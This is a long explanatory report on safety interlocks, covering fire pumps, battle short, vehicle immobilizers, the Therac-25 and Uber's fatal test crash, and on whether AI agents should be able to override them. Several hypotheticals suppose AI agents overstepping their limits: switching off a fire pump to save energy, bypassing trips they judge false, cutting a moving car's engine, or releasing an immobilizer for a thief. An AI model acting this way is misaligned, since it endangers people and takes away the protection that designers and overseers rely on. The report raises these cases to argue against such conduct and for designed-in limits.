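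The rules let a fire pump's motor run under heavy overload. NFPA's *Working Draft of NEC Code-Making Panel 13 Meeting Output* (2024) prohibits protective assemblies certified for fire pumps from cutting the power within two minutes at six times the motor's full-load current, or within ten minutes at three times. An ordinary motor's overload relay would typically trip within half a minute at six times full-load current. The draft also forbids a breaker whose trip point people can adjust on site, so neither the owner nor an agent could lower it to protect the motor.

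A fire pump can look like an easy place to save energy. EC&M's *Energy Management Systems and the NEC* (2014) describes one as a big motor that draws a huge current when it starts, hasn't run for three weeks and isn't needed for anyone's daily work. An AI agent looking for savings could easily conclude from the pump's operating log that it should be switched off. The National Electrical Code (NEC) forbids energy management systems to disconnect fire pumps, elevators, emergency lighting, ventilation that removes hazardous gas, or essential electrical systems in health care buildings.

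The software is allowed to read the pump's data, which can help reveal faults. For example, a small second pump keeps up the pressure in the pipes, and if it starts too often, there may be a leak. The software can also switch off less important equipment when the main pump starts, to reduce the load on the power supply. But a trip-only permission, which suits a furnace, would be dangerous here because stopping the pump is the harmful act.

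Two other exceptions depend on the site. The same draft lets a vital generator "operate to failure" if the local code authority decides that stopping it would put people in greater danger. The overload sensor may then sound an alarm instead of cutting the power, but authorised staff must supervise the alarm. NFPA's *Working Draft of NEC Code-Making Panel 10 Meeting Output* (2024) waives ground-fault protection of the main supply equipment for continuous industrial processes where an abrupt shutdown would add hazards.

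### Battle short

Military equipment often has a switch for suspending its protection in combat. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, from US Navy training material, describes one for shipboard computers that bypasses the interlocks that cut the power when a computer overheats. The crew would usually need this only in battle, when losing the use of a computer could be worse than damaging it. Some of the computers also have a horn that warns of overheating.

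According to *TM 9-6115-669-13&P*, a US Army manual for a generator that powers a radar system, battle short keeps the generator running despite overheating or faults in oil pressure, oil temperature, voltage or battery charging. The generator still shuts down for an overload or the wrong frequency. The manual for a related set, *TM 9-6115-668-13*, says the fault indicators keep working during battle short, so the crew can see which faults have occurred.

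The Army generator normally enters battle short automatically, on a signal from the radar's control equipment during certain phases of operation. Its manual tells operators to use the hand-operated switch only for short periods. So a machine already suspends a safety device without human action, although engineers chose in advance which signal would trigger battle short and which faults it could override.

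*Battleshort brief discussion* (2020), a personal blog post and so a weak source, describes a battle short on nuclear-powered ships that removes all of the propulsion plant's automatic protection, leaving only the crew to prevent damage to the reactor core. The commanding officer would decide whether to use it, and might decide before entering dangerous waters, because it could be too late once the ship is taking heavy damage.

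| Exception | Who decides | When | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire pump | The code committee | Years before any fire | Losing the water is worse than losing the motor |
| Vital generator | The local code authority | Normally before the generator enters service | Stopping it would put people in greater danger |
| Army radar generator | Engineers choose the faults; a signal or an operator starts the override | During certain phases of the radar's operation | The radar needs uninterrupted power |
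| Naval reactor | The commanding officer | Possibly before entering danger | Battle damage is likely, and the ship must keep moving |

### Deciding in advance or at the moment of danger

Protection should not always come first, because putting overload trips on fire pumps would leave some building without water in a fire. Likewise, an agent that could never override any protection might be unable to stop a trip from doing more harm than the fault.

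But the fire pump's main motor runs only for fires and tests, so the committee could work out in advance what would be at stake whenever it overheated, and nobody has to decide during a fire. A ship's computer runs every day. It should shut down if it overheats in harbour, but perhaps not if it overheats under attack, so the designers gave it a switch that overrides the shutdown. An agent's judgement could add something only where the stakes change like this.

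There is a reasonable case for using that judgement. Imagine an underground car park that is flooding with a driver trapped inside. The drainage pump is overloaded and about to trip, because its designers didn't think of it as life-saving equipment and gave it ordinary protection. An agent that can see the driver on a camera could act long before an engineer arrived, and delay the trip by ten minutes. No list of exceptions will cover every such case, and the Army generator shows that an override doesn't always need a person to start it.

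However, the signal to the Army generator indicates that the radar needs power, not that the oil pressure sensor is wrong. Similarly, the captain accepts that the reactor's instruments may be right but puts the ship first. These are precedents for weighing one harm against another. They don't support letting an agent bypass a trip because it believes the trip is false, as in the fired heater example.

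An agent could also misjudge the stakes. The driver may already have climbed out, and an overheating cable in a flooded car park endangers rescuers. Someone could invent an emergency to get the protection switched off. A captain can be deceived too, but has training, can consult a crew, and will have to answer for the decision.

It also matters what an override puts at risk. Omitting or overriding protection on fire pumps and vital generators, or using the Army's battle short, mainly risks equipment to protect people or a mission. The naval reactor is the exception, since damage to its core would endanger the crew. A carbon monoxide alarm and a 5-milliampere ground-fault breaker protect people directly, so the fire pump example does not justify letting an agent disable either.

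In the car park, the agent should first start any spare pump and switch off other equipment on the same supply, which might keep an upstream breaker from tripping. That won't be enough if the pump itself is overloaded. Designers who expect emergencies they can't list could build in a small battle short. For example, they might let the agent delay only the overload trip, once, for ten minutes. Short-circuit and ground-fault protection would stay on, and a warning light would show that the delay was active. The pump would need a different kind of protection from a household breaker, which trips when a metal strip bends, because software can't prevent the bending. The agent would still have to decide whether to use the delay, and a wrong decision would most likely burn out the motor, a risk the designers would already have accepted.

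## Vehicle immobilizers and remote shutdown

Whether a car can stop safely depends on where it is, unlike a furnace, which can usually stop safely, or a fire pump, which should almost never stop. Losing the engine is a nuisance in a driveway, but in the middle lane of a motorway it can kill the driver and the people behind. An AI agent could therefore do serious harm even if it could only trigger a car's protective devices and never release them.

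### How an immobilizer works

An immobilizer prevents a car from driving under its own power unless the right key is present. The key contains a chip that stores the same secret code as the car. When the driver turns the key or presses the start button, the car sends the chip a random number. The chip combines the number with the secret code and sends back the result. A computer in the car makes the same calculation and lets the engine start or the electric motor drive only if the results match. The number is different each time, so a thief can't start the car by replaying an old reply.

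An immobilizer keeps a parked car from starting, whereas a smoke alarm stays quiet until it detects smoke. The driver releases the immobilizer for every trip, and it engages again afterwards. Releasing it is routine and harmless as long as only authorized people can do it.

Car theft is a road safety problem, although owners mostly want an immobilizer to protect their property. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says the 1968 theft-protection standard was based on evidence that unauthorised drivers were far more likely to cause accidents, injuries and deaths. The current version, eCFR's *Standard No. 114; Theft protection and rollaway prevention*, is still meant to reduce crashes. In its *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend FMVSS 114* (2023), Safety Research & Strategies asked for a tougher compliance test, citing continuing harm from Hyundai and Kia cars with inadequate theft protection.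 An agent that releases an immobilizer for a thief endangers strangers as well as the car.

### Other devices that stop a car

Three other devices can have similar effects, but they respond to different things and answer to different people.

| Device | Why it stops the car | Who can release it | What it does to a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immobilizer | The right key is missing | Anyone with the key | Nothing, if it follows the UN rules |
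| Alcohol interlock | The driver's breath contains alcohol, or a calibration is overdue | A sober driver, or a service centre if the calibration is overdue | Asks for further breath tests, normally without stopping the engine |
| Lender's starter interrupt | The borrower has missed a payment | The lender | Normally nothing until the next start |
| Remote slowdown service | The owner has reported a theft | The service's staff, working with police | Gradually reduces its power |

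Courts and licensing authorities require alcohol interlocks for people caught drink-driving, and these devices clearly protect other road users. *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026), from the American campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, counts attempts to start a car. One person can make several in a morning, so the number of dangerous journeys prevented may be lower, but it would still be large. An agent should not help a driver get past a breath test, just as it should not disable a carbon monoxide alarm.

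Lenders use a starter interrupt to enforce a debt, so it isn't a safety device, even though it may use the same wires as an immobilizer. If it is released by mistake, the lender loses some leverage. Engaging it by mistake could leave a borrower unable to drive a sick child to hospital, with no safety benefit to offset that risk.

General Motors' OnStar offers the best-known service for slowing stolen cars remotely. Police first confirm that they can see the car and that conditions are safe, and then OnStar slows it. The service can also prevent the car from being started again, which is much less dangerous because the car has already stopped.

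### What the rules say about a running engine

UN Regulation No. 116 (R116), available on the European Union's law website, EUR-Lex, covers locks, alarms and immobilizers. The UN later split it into three regulations. The one for immobilizers, R162, took effect in September 2021 and has the same main requirements as R116. PSQCA's *Uniform Technical Prescriptions Concerning Approval of Immobilizers* (2022), a Pakistani standard, reproduces R162's original text.

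An immobilizer must not be able to engage while the ignition is in the engine-running position, except in emergency vehicles and vehicles whose engines drive other machinery, such as a crane. The exception applies only when the vehicle is stationary with its parking brake on. An ambulance crew can therefore leave the engine running at an accident without letting a passer-by drive the ambulance away.

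The regulations also prohibit an immobilizer from applying the brakes or making the vehicle unsafe, "even in the case of malfunction". R116's rules for car alarms likewise prohibit a panic alarm, which an occupant sets off from inside, from stopping a running engine. The rule-makers evidently considered a sudden loss of power more dangerous than theft.

The rules also require an immobilizer to engage without any extra action by the driver, for example within a minute of the driver removing the key. It must be impossible to override permanently. If someone releases it by remote control and does nothing further to start the car, it must engage again within five minutes. A remote control must have at least 50,000 possible codes, and must either change its code after each use or limit guessing so that trying them all would take ten days.

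This five-minute limit would reduce the harm from some of an agent's mistakes. If an agent disabled the immobilizer on the wrong car in a car park, the immobilizer would soon turn back on. But a thief already in the driver's seat would have enough time to drive away.

American law gives less guidance on remote commands. The US standard requires the starting system to prevent normal starting once the driver removes the key, and also to block steering, forward movement or both. In a car with a "park" position, switching off the engine must not block steering or movement unless the transmission is locked in park. This protects a driver whose engine stops while the car is moving, but the standard has no direct equivalent of the UN ban on engaging an immobilizer while the engine is running.

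Its definition of a key does matter for AI agents. In the version reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, a key can be "a physical device or an electronic code" that lets the operator start the engine. An agent that holds such a code therefore has the key, even if its owner only meant to let it warm up the car.

### Shared parts and cybersecurity

The UN rules require much less separation than the standards for process plants. R162 allows manufacturers to build the immobilizer into the engine management system. The immobilizer can work by blocking a control unit that the car needs for driving or, in diesels and aftermarket installations, by disabling at least two separate circuits, such as the starter and the fuel supply.

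Sharing parts makes theft harder, because a thief can't just unplug a separate box, and the regulation requires that replacing a major component to get past the immobilizer be difficult and slow. In exchange for this resistance to tampering, makers have given up some of the immobilizer's independence, since software that can change the engine computer may be able to release the immobilizer, or stop the engine without involving the immobilizer.

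Another UN regulation, R155, covers the cybersecurity of these connections. Carmakers must have a certified system for managing cyber risks during a model's development, production and use on the road. They must assess each model's risks, including those from suppliers, then add protections and test them. They must also monitor for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulation of functions that remotely operate vehicle systems, such as the immobilizer. The European Union has applied R155 to all new cars since July 2024.

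R155 should make it harder for an intruder to reach the immobilizer through the car's entertainment system. But it doesn't specify which commands an authorised AI assistant may send, and a mistaken command from the maker's own assistant isn't an attack. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, reports that a UN working group on AI is still drafting a reference document, due in June 2027.

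Driverless cars are prompting changes to the immobilizer rules, which were written for drivers who remove a key and open a door. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R162* (2026) describes a proposal that would clarify how immobilizers engage and exempt some vehicles, including those without manual controls, as well as certain automated driving activated with an authorised digital key. Regulators sent the proposal to a vote in June 2026. That month they adopted a new regulation on automated driving and 92 related amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (2026).

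Some exemption makes sense, because a driverless taxi that immobilized itself whenever a passenger got out would block the road. But the taxi's driving software may also decide when the journey is over and the car should be locked down. A mistake about where the car has stopped could then affect both decisions.

### Cars that stopped for the wrong reason

In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia stopped working after their factory-fitted satellite security modules lost their connection. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) reports sudden engine shutdowns and blocked fuel delivery. Stahie (2025), in *Porsche Cars Have Begun Dying in Russia*, adds that some cars stalled mid-trip.

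Nobody had established the cause. A representative of the dealership group Rolf suggested that someone might have disabled the cars deliberately, but offered no evidence. Ynet's *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert* gives a simpler explanation, that the module treated the lost signal as jamming by a thief and engaged the immobilizer. This response would be reasonable in a locked, parked car but bad in a moving one, and cars often lose satellite reception for innocent reasons.

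Designers of plant shutdown systems often make a lost signal cause a trip, because stopping the plant is usually safe. That reasoning does not apply to a car on the road. If the reports of cars stalling mid-route are right, the modules did what R162 is meant to prevent. The Moscow Times also reports that some owners restarted their cars by disabling the security module, so the false trips left those cars with less protection against theft.

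Intoxalock's alcohol interlocks need regular calibration at a service centre. CT Mirror (2026) reports that the company could not carry this out after a cyberattack on 14 March 2026. Some customers whose calibration fell due could not start their cars, even if they were sober. Intoxalock had itself paused some of its systems as a precaution, and normal service resumed on 22 March.

Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026) puts the company's customer base at about 150,000 drivers in 46 states, but far fewer were stranded. Intoxalock estimated that 7% to 10% of its 6,000 Connecticut customers, or 420 to 600 people, had needed a calibration during the first week. The same share nationally would be 10,500 to 15,000 drivers, although the outage seems to have affected mainly the eastern states and some of these drivers received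 extensions. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) reports that thousands were unable to drive, which is consistent with this estimate.

Four days after the attack, Intoxalock began giving affected customers ten more days to have their devices calibrated. This was a well-chosen bypass because it was temporary and drivers still had to pass the breath test. An agent could probably have offered the extension on the first day if the company and the authorities had already agreed that any outage would trigger one. The agent would only need to confirm that the service was down, and would have no power over the breath test.

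The third case involved a security flaw, but no drivers were reported stranded. Car dealers, mostly in Southern California, had installed anti-theft devices sold as KARR and SWDS. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* describes how the flaw could let a stranger nearby unlock the doors or keep the car from starting. The researchers estimated that it affected at least 2.2 million cars. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18411* (2026), an official Spanish record, attributes the flaw to a single security key shared by all the devices and rates its severity as high.

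Many owners didn't know they had the device, because it stayed active even if they had declined to buy the service. The manufacturer released a fix on 20 July 2026, but owners had to install it through an app. R155 would have been little help, because it covers cars as their makers submit them for approval, and the United States does not apply it.

The device was designed to prevent a car from starting but could not shut off a running engine, so the flaw did not let an attacker cut the engine on a motorway. The researchers recommend that connecting a new phone should also require someone to press a button inside the car. That would prevent a stranger in the street, or an AI agent acting alone, from adding a phone that can control the car.

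Better security is feasible at this price. UC San Diego's *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* found robust protection in three of the six products it examined.

### What an in-car assistant can command

Carmakers have published some limits on their AI assistants. In January 2024, Volkswagen announced that it would add ChatGPT to its voice assistant later that year. It said drivers would be able to control entertainment, navigation and air conditioning by voice, but that ChatGPT itself would have no access to vehicle data. Tesla stated in its July 2025 release notes that its assistant, Grok, did not issue commands to the car. By December 2025, Tesla had loosened this limit, and Grok could set and change navigation destinations. None of these announcements gave the assistant control of an immobilizer.

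The owner's phone may be an easier way to release the car. Tesla's app can unlock a car and let someone drive it without a key, so an AI agent that can operate the phone could do this even if the dashboard assistant can only change the radio station. UN regulators adopted rules for digital keys in 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and each key is another credential an agent might be able to use.

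A carmaker that wanted to limit an agent would have to apply the limits in the car, because commands from the dashboard, the phone and the maker's servers all arrive there. If the car blocks the immobilizer from engaging at speed, that limit applies whichever program sent the command.

### A stolen car that isn't stolen

Suppose a father notices at nine in the evening that the family's car is gone. He tells the family's AI assistant that someone has stolen it and asks the assistant to stop the car. In fact, his 18-year-old daughter has taken the spare key and is driving on the motorway at 110 km/h to a friend's house. The assistant can see the car's location and speed, and in this example it can also send commands to the engine.

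| Action | If a thief is driving | If the daughter is driving |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the engine now | The car may stop in a live lane, endangering everyone nearby | The same |
| Ask for a slowdown, with police watching | Police may recover the car fairly safely | She has a frightening but probably safe stop |
| Block the next start | The thief has to abandon the car at the next stop | She may be stranded at night |
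| Call the daughter and the police | The thief keeps driving while police look for the car | The family clears up the mistake in minutes |

The assistant might be quite good at working out who is driving. The immobilizer accepted the spare key, and the daughter's phone is moving along the same road as the car. A burglar could have taken both the key and the phone, but it is more likely that the daughter is driving. A more capable assistant would misidentify the driver less often.

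But cutting the engine is a bad choice even if a thief is driving. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 30 metres a second, and the drivers behind have little time to react if it loses power. The driver may also lose some power assistance for steering and braking. The assistant can therefore reject that option without knowing who is driving, and the car should refuse the command in any case.

Blocking the next start is more appealing because it takes effect only once the car has stopped. If the daughter stops for fuel, she can wait inside and phone home. But if she pulls onto the hard shoulder with a warning light on and turns off the engine, the block could strand her beside fast traffic. Releasing the immobilizer would then be safer, and the release would have to work even without a phone signal.

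R162 already permits one suitable method of release, a keypad inside the car with at least 10,000 possible codes. A family code would let the daughter drive on and would stop most thieves. The block could also expire after a few hours unless the police confirmed the theft, so that a forgotten report didn't strand someone the next morning.

Doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than slowing a stolen car. A thief might be driving through a town at twice the speed limit, with the nearest patrol car twenty minutes away. An agent that saw this on the car's cameras could gently reduce the power before anyone else could act. That could save a pedestrian, but it could also slow the car in front of a lorry that the cameras had missed, or leave the thief stuck on a level crossing. A slowdown service relies on police who can see the road around the car, so an agent with only the car's own view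 should ask the police before acting.

The father's report might also be a lie. After a separation, a man who still has access to the family account could report the car stolen to strand his former wife. The assistant would detect a familiar voice, a valid account and a car moving away from home, just as it would if the report were honest. It could still call the driver, but it should not tell the man where she is. It could give the location to the police and let them decide whether to ask for a slowdown.

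## Therac-25 and Uber's test car, two machines that lost independent protection

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its factory-fitted automatic emergency brake was off. Uber had arranged for the brake to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Three decades earlier, the maker of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had left out hardware interlocks because it trusted software to do their job. People, not AI agents, made both decisions at the design stage, and their reasons may also appeal to designers of AI agents.

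### How the Therac-25 worked

The Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), used an electron beam in two ways. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the electrons over the treatment area. For deeper ones, the beam struck a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current. A turntable rotated the equipment for each treatment into the beam. If the machine produced the X-ray current without the target and filter in place, it could badly overdose a patient.

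*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) compares the machine with AECL's earlier Therac-20. The Therac-20 also had two modes and a computer, but its designers had added the computer to a machine that could already run without one. Independent circuits monitored how the electron beam was spread, and mechanical interlocks enforced safe operation of the rest of the machine. For the Therac-25, AECL gave much of this work to software and decided not to keep all the protective hardware. One computer both moved the turntable and checked that it was in the right position.

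AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those exposed, though the Therac-25 overdoses hit smaller areas.

| Hospital | Date | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
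| Marietta, Georgia | June 1985 | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario | July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
| Yakima, Washington | December 1985 | Lower than in 1987 | Needed skin grafts; minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas | March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
| Tyler, Texas | April 1986 | About 25,000, from AECL's later measurement | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
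| Yakima, Washington | January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

### The fault that blew fuses in Chicago

The operator in Tyler had typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within a few seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the software detected edits only at the start of that period, so it did not register her correction when it set the beam. Another part of the program read the new letter and moved the turntable to the electron position. The patient received a beam set for X-rays through the equipment for electrons.

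The console showed a dose that was much too low because the radiation had overwhelmed the dose sensors. The operator pressed one key to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the machine fired again. Pauses were routine on the Therac-25. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days, and operators could restart up to five times before the machine required a full reset.

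Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then looked for the same problem on his Therac-20. Its fuses had been blowing and its breakers tripping ever since the centre acquired it, sometimes three times a week when a new class of students arrived, and then not for months. He found that students edited the treatment settings in unusual ways, and some of their edits triggered the fault that had killed the patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20, independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault blew some fuses but harmed nobody.

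This is unusually good evidence for hardware protection because two machines had the same fault but different safeguards. But it covers only the Tyler fault. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, and that the causes of the first three overdoses remain uncertain.

The second Yakima overdose, in 1987, had a different cause. The software checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on every pass through the set-up routine, but the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the position for aligning the patient, with no target or filter in place.

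In Tyler, the software set up the machine wrongly, and in Yakima, the software check that should have caught a wrong position did not run. Once the protection was moved into the controller's program, it was vulnerable to the same kind of programming mistake as the controller.

### The hardware AECL added

A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended in September 1985 that a separate sensor verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for an independent interlock in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January. AECL did not fit one at that time. It suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It changed the switches and some software, then told hospitals that its analysis showed at least a 100,000-fold improvement.

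Four of the six overdoses came after the consultant's recommendation. AECL's claimed improvement also made overdoses harder to recognise. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the staff did not believe the machine could be responsible, partly because of AECL's figure. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

A turntable sensor would probably have prevented the 1987 overdose in Yakima, where the turntable was in a position not meant for any treatment. It might not have prevented the overdoses in Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the operator had asked for but the beam was wrong. The machine also needed a check on the radiation itself.

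After the Tyler accidents, AECL first told hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. This blocked the only known route to the overdose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that AECL's letter to hospitals did not describe the defect or the danger. After the second Yakima accident, the FDA asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment until they had approved corrections.

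The final plan, in July 1987, included an independent circuit that would shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. The old software had needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. AECL also added the turntable sensor and interlocks that kept the beam off when the turntable was in the wrong position. After any fault in measuring the dose, the operator would now have to re-enter the whole treatment. A later safety analysis recommended more hardware, mainly interlocks to back up the software's control of the beam's spread and energy.

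Edward Miller, who led the FDA's enforcement of radiation standards, could not say that AECL had found every dangerous software fault, but he was confident that the added safety features would prevent another catastrophe. Without independent hardware, he would have needed much more confidence in the code.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching at about 45 mph under the control of Uber's experimental driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes what happened next in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

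The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber's software never identified her as a pedestrian. An attentive driver could have braked as much as 3.5 seconds after the sensors detected her and still stopped in time.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
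| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time Uber's software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, even though she was walking steadily across the road. The software's design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

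The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

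Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. Uber also let braking increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, but only 1.2 seconds remained.

The operator was supposed to be the safeguard, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

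### What the Volvo's own brake might have done

The XC90 came with a system that warned the driver of a collision ahead and braked if the driver did not react. It worked normally when a person drove the test car, but switched off whenever Uber's experimental controller was driving.

Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. With no reaction from the operator, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 cases, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

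These results come from the system's own maker and assume ideal sensors. Uber's car was travelling at about 43 to 44 mph, the upper end of the system's stated range for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course, where a real XC90 either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it. The tests support the NTSB's conclusion that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

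In the simulation, the Volvo system started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. Its main advantage was that it could brake hard at once, which Uber's software was not allowed to do. A protective device can therefore help even if the controller has better sensors and a much more detailed picture of the road.

### Does a capable controller make the device redundant?

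The argument for leaving out a separate safety device is that a sufficiently capable controller makes it redundant and that two systems controlling the same equipment can conflict. AECL relied mainly on redundancy. Uber's stated reasons concerned conflict, but it also had to assume that its software and operator could manage without the car's factory-installed automatic braking.

The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over two years before the first overdose there, and Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. This experience showed that the controllers usually worked, but an emergency device is needed only on the rare occasions when they fail.

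A good record may also depend on the device that a designer wants to remove. Much of the Therac-25's software came from earlier machines, where faults could pass unnoticed because the hardware stopped them from hurting anyone. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular context, so software that was safe in one machine may not be safe in another. An AI agent that has run a furnace for years with a working shutoff has not shown that it could run the furnace safely without one. Its designers would need to know how often the shutoff had acted and why.

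AECL's 1983 safety analysis also excluded programming errors, although the software was the part of the machine that most needed testing. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justification. When a Vancouver clinic added its own interlock on the electron current, AECL called it redundant. Other hospitals disagreed, and the later overdose in Yakima suggests they were right to want checks outside the software.

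Modern driverless cars make the first premise harder to dismiss. Waymo (2026) found that over more than 220 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with reported injuries than human drivers in the same areas. A controller that good seldom needs an emergency brake, so a larger share of the brake's interventions will be mistakes.

The better the driver, the larger the share of an emergency brake's stops that are mistakes. Suppose the brake acts by mistake once every 100,000 miles, or 100 times in 10 million miles. Over that distance, it would act correctly 1,000 times for a poor driver who needs it once every 10,000 miles, but only once for an excellent driver who needs it once every 10 million miles. Each mistaken stop might cause a rear-end collision, so the brake could do more harm than good for the excellent driver.

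This is a good reason to improve the brake, for instance by making it wait until a collision is almost certain. Switching it off makes sense only if its mistaken stops do more harm than the crashes it prevents and nobody can make it more accurate. Uber later removed its one-second delay and reported no increase in false hard braking, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. The case for switching off protection was much weaker on the Therac-25, because a false trip delayed treatment, while a failure to trip could kill the patient.

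Designers also cannot count on a person to replace the device. On the day of the first overdose in Tyler, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator had only the console, which indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. As a controller becomes more capable and seems safer to depend on, the person monitoring it therefore becomes less likely to catch its failures.

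### Resolving the conflicts

The second premise is partly true. According to Uber and Volvo, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake unit also had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. Streetsblog reports Uber's broader explanation that the Volvo was designed for a human driver and its automatic brake was incompatible with the self-driving system.

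Uber fixed both problems before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash. It moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which emergency command should take priority. These changes resolved the conflicts and let the factory brake stay enabled while Uber's software drove.

The priority rule is the harder part. The obvious rule, applying the greater of two braking commands, can go wrong if the controller is steering around an obstacle, because hard braking leaves the tyres less grip for turning. Such a conflict could have arisen in Tempe. At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to pass Herzberg on the right, and the Volvo system would have started braking a tenth of a second later. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the steering plan was no longer possible, so braking would have been the better choice.

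Uber's new rule gives priority to one system or the other depending on the circumstances. If the driving software can cancel the brake, it might do so because of the same mistake that made braking necessary, as in the fired heater example. A safer design would put the rule in the brake unit and let the driving software delay the brake only under narrow conditions that the unit could check independently, such as a swerve already under way.

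The device must also signal the controller when it acts. Otherwise, when the brake slows a car, driving software set to hold 45 mph might open the throttle against it. The signal can prevent this without giving the software any power over the brake.

The Therac-20 resolved conflicts between its software and its protective circuits more simply. If the software commanded a dangerous beam, the circuits blocked it. This rule worked because turning off the beam was nearly always safe. A similar rule is likely to cause more trouble in cars, where braking at the wrong moment can be dangerous.

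Until Uber had a fix, it should have made up for the missing protection in another way, as a refinery should when it bypasses a trip. It could have tested on a closed track, driven more slowly or kept the second operator. Uber's own emergency braking did not make up for the loss, and the NTSB found that it was in some respects worse than the system it replaced.

### Backup brakes in driverless cars

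Waymo's cars have no operator to take over, so the company builds the backups into the car. Waymo describes backup steering, separate power supplies for critical driving systems, and a second braking system that can stop the car if the first fails. It first publicly described the onboard computer in August 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026). Fox News explains that two computing systems normally run in parallel, and if one develops a fault, the other can take over.

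None of these backups would necessarily have helped in Tempe. The NTSB found nothing wrong with the Volvo's brakes, and Uber's system reported no sensor or computer failure. The software didn't command hard braking. A second set of brakes would have needed the same command, and a second computer running the same software would probably have made the same mistake. Fox News also distinguishes equipment failures from software mistakes, citing a recall of 3,871 Waymo cars after some drove into closed freeway construction zones with no sign of a computer fault.

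Waymo's list does include independent collision avoidance systems that constantly scan the road, which are closer to the Volvo's emergency brake. They would add much less protection if they shared the main driving software's cameras and object-recognition model. A regulator could test their independence by feeding the main software a false picture of an empty road and checking whether the car still brakes for a dummy.

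## Machine guards and the European Machinery Regulation

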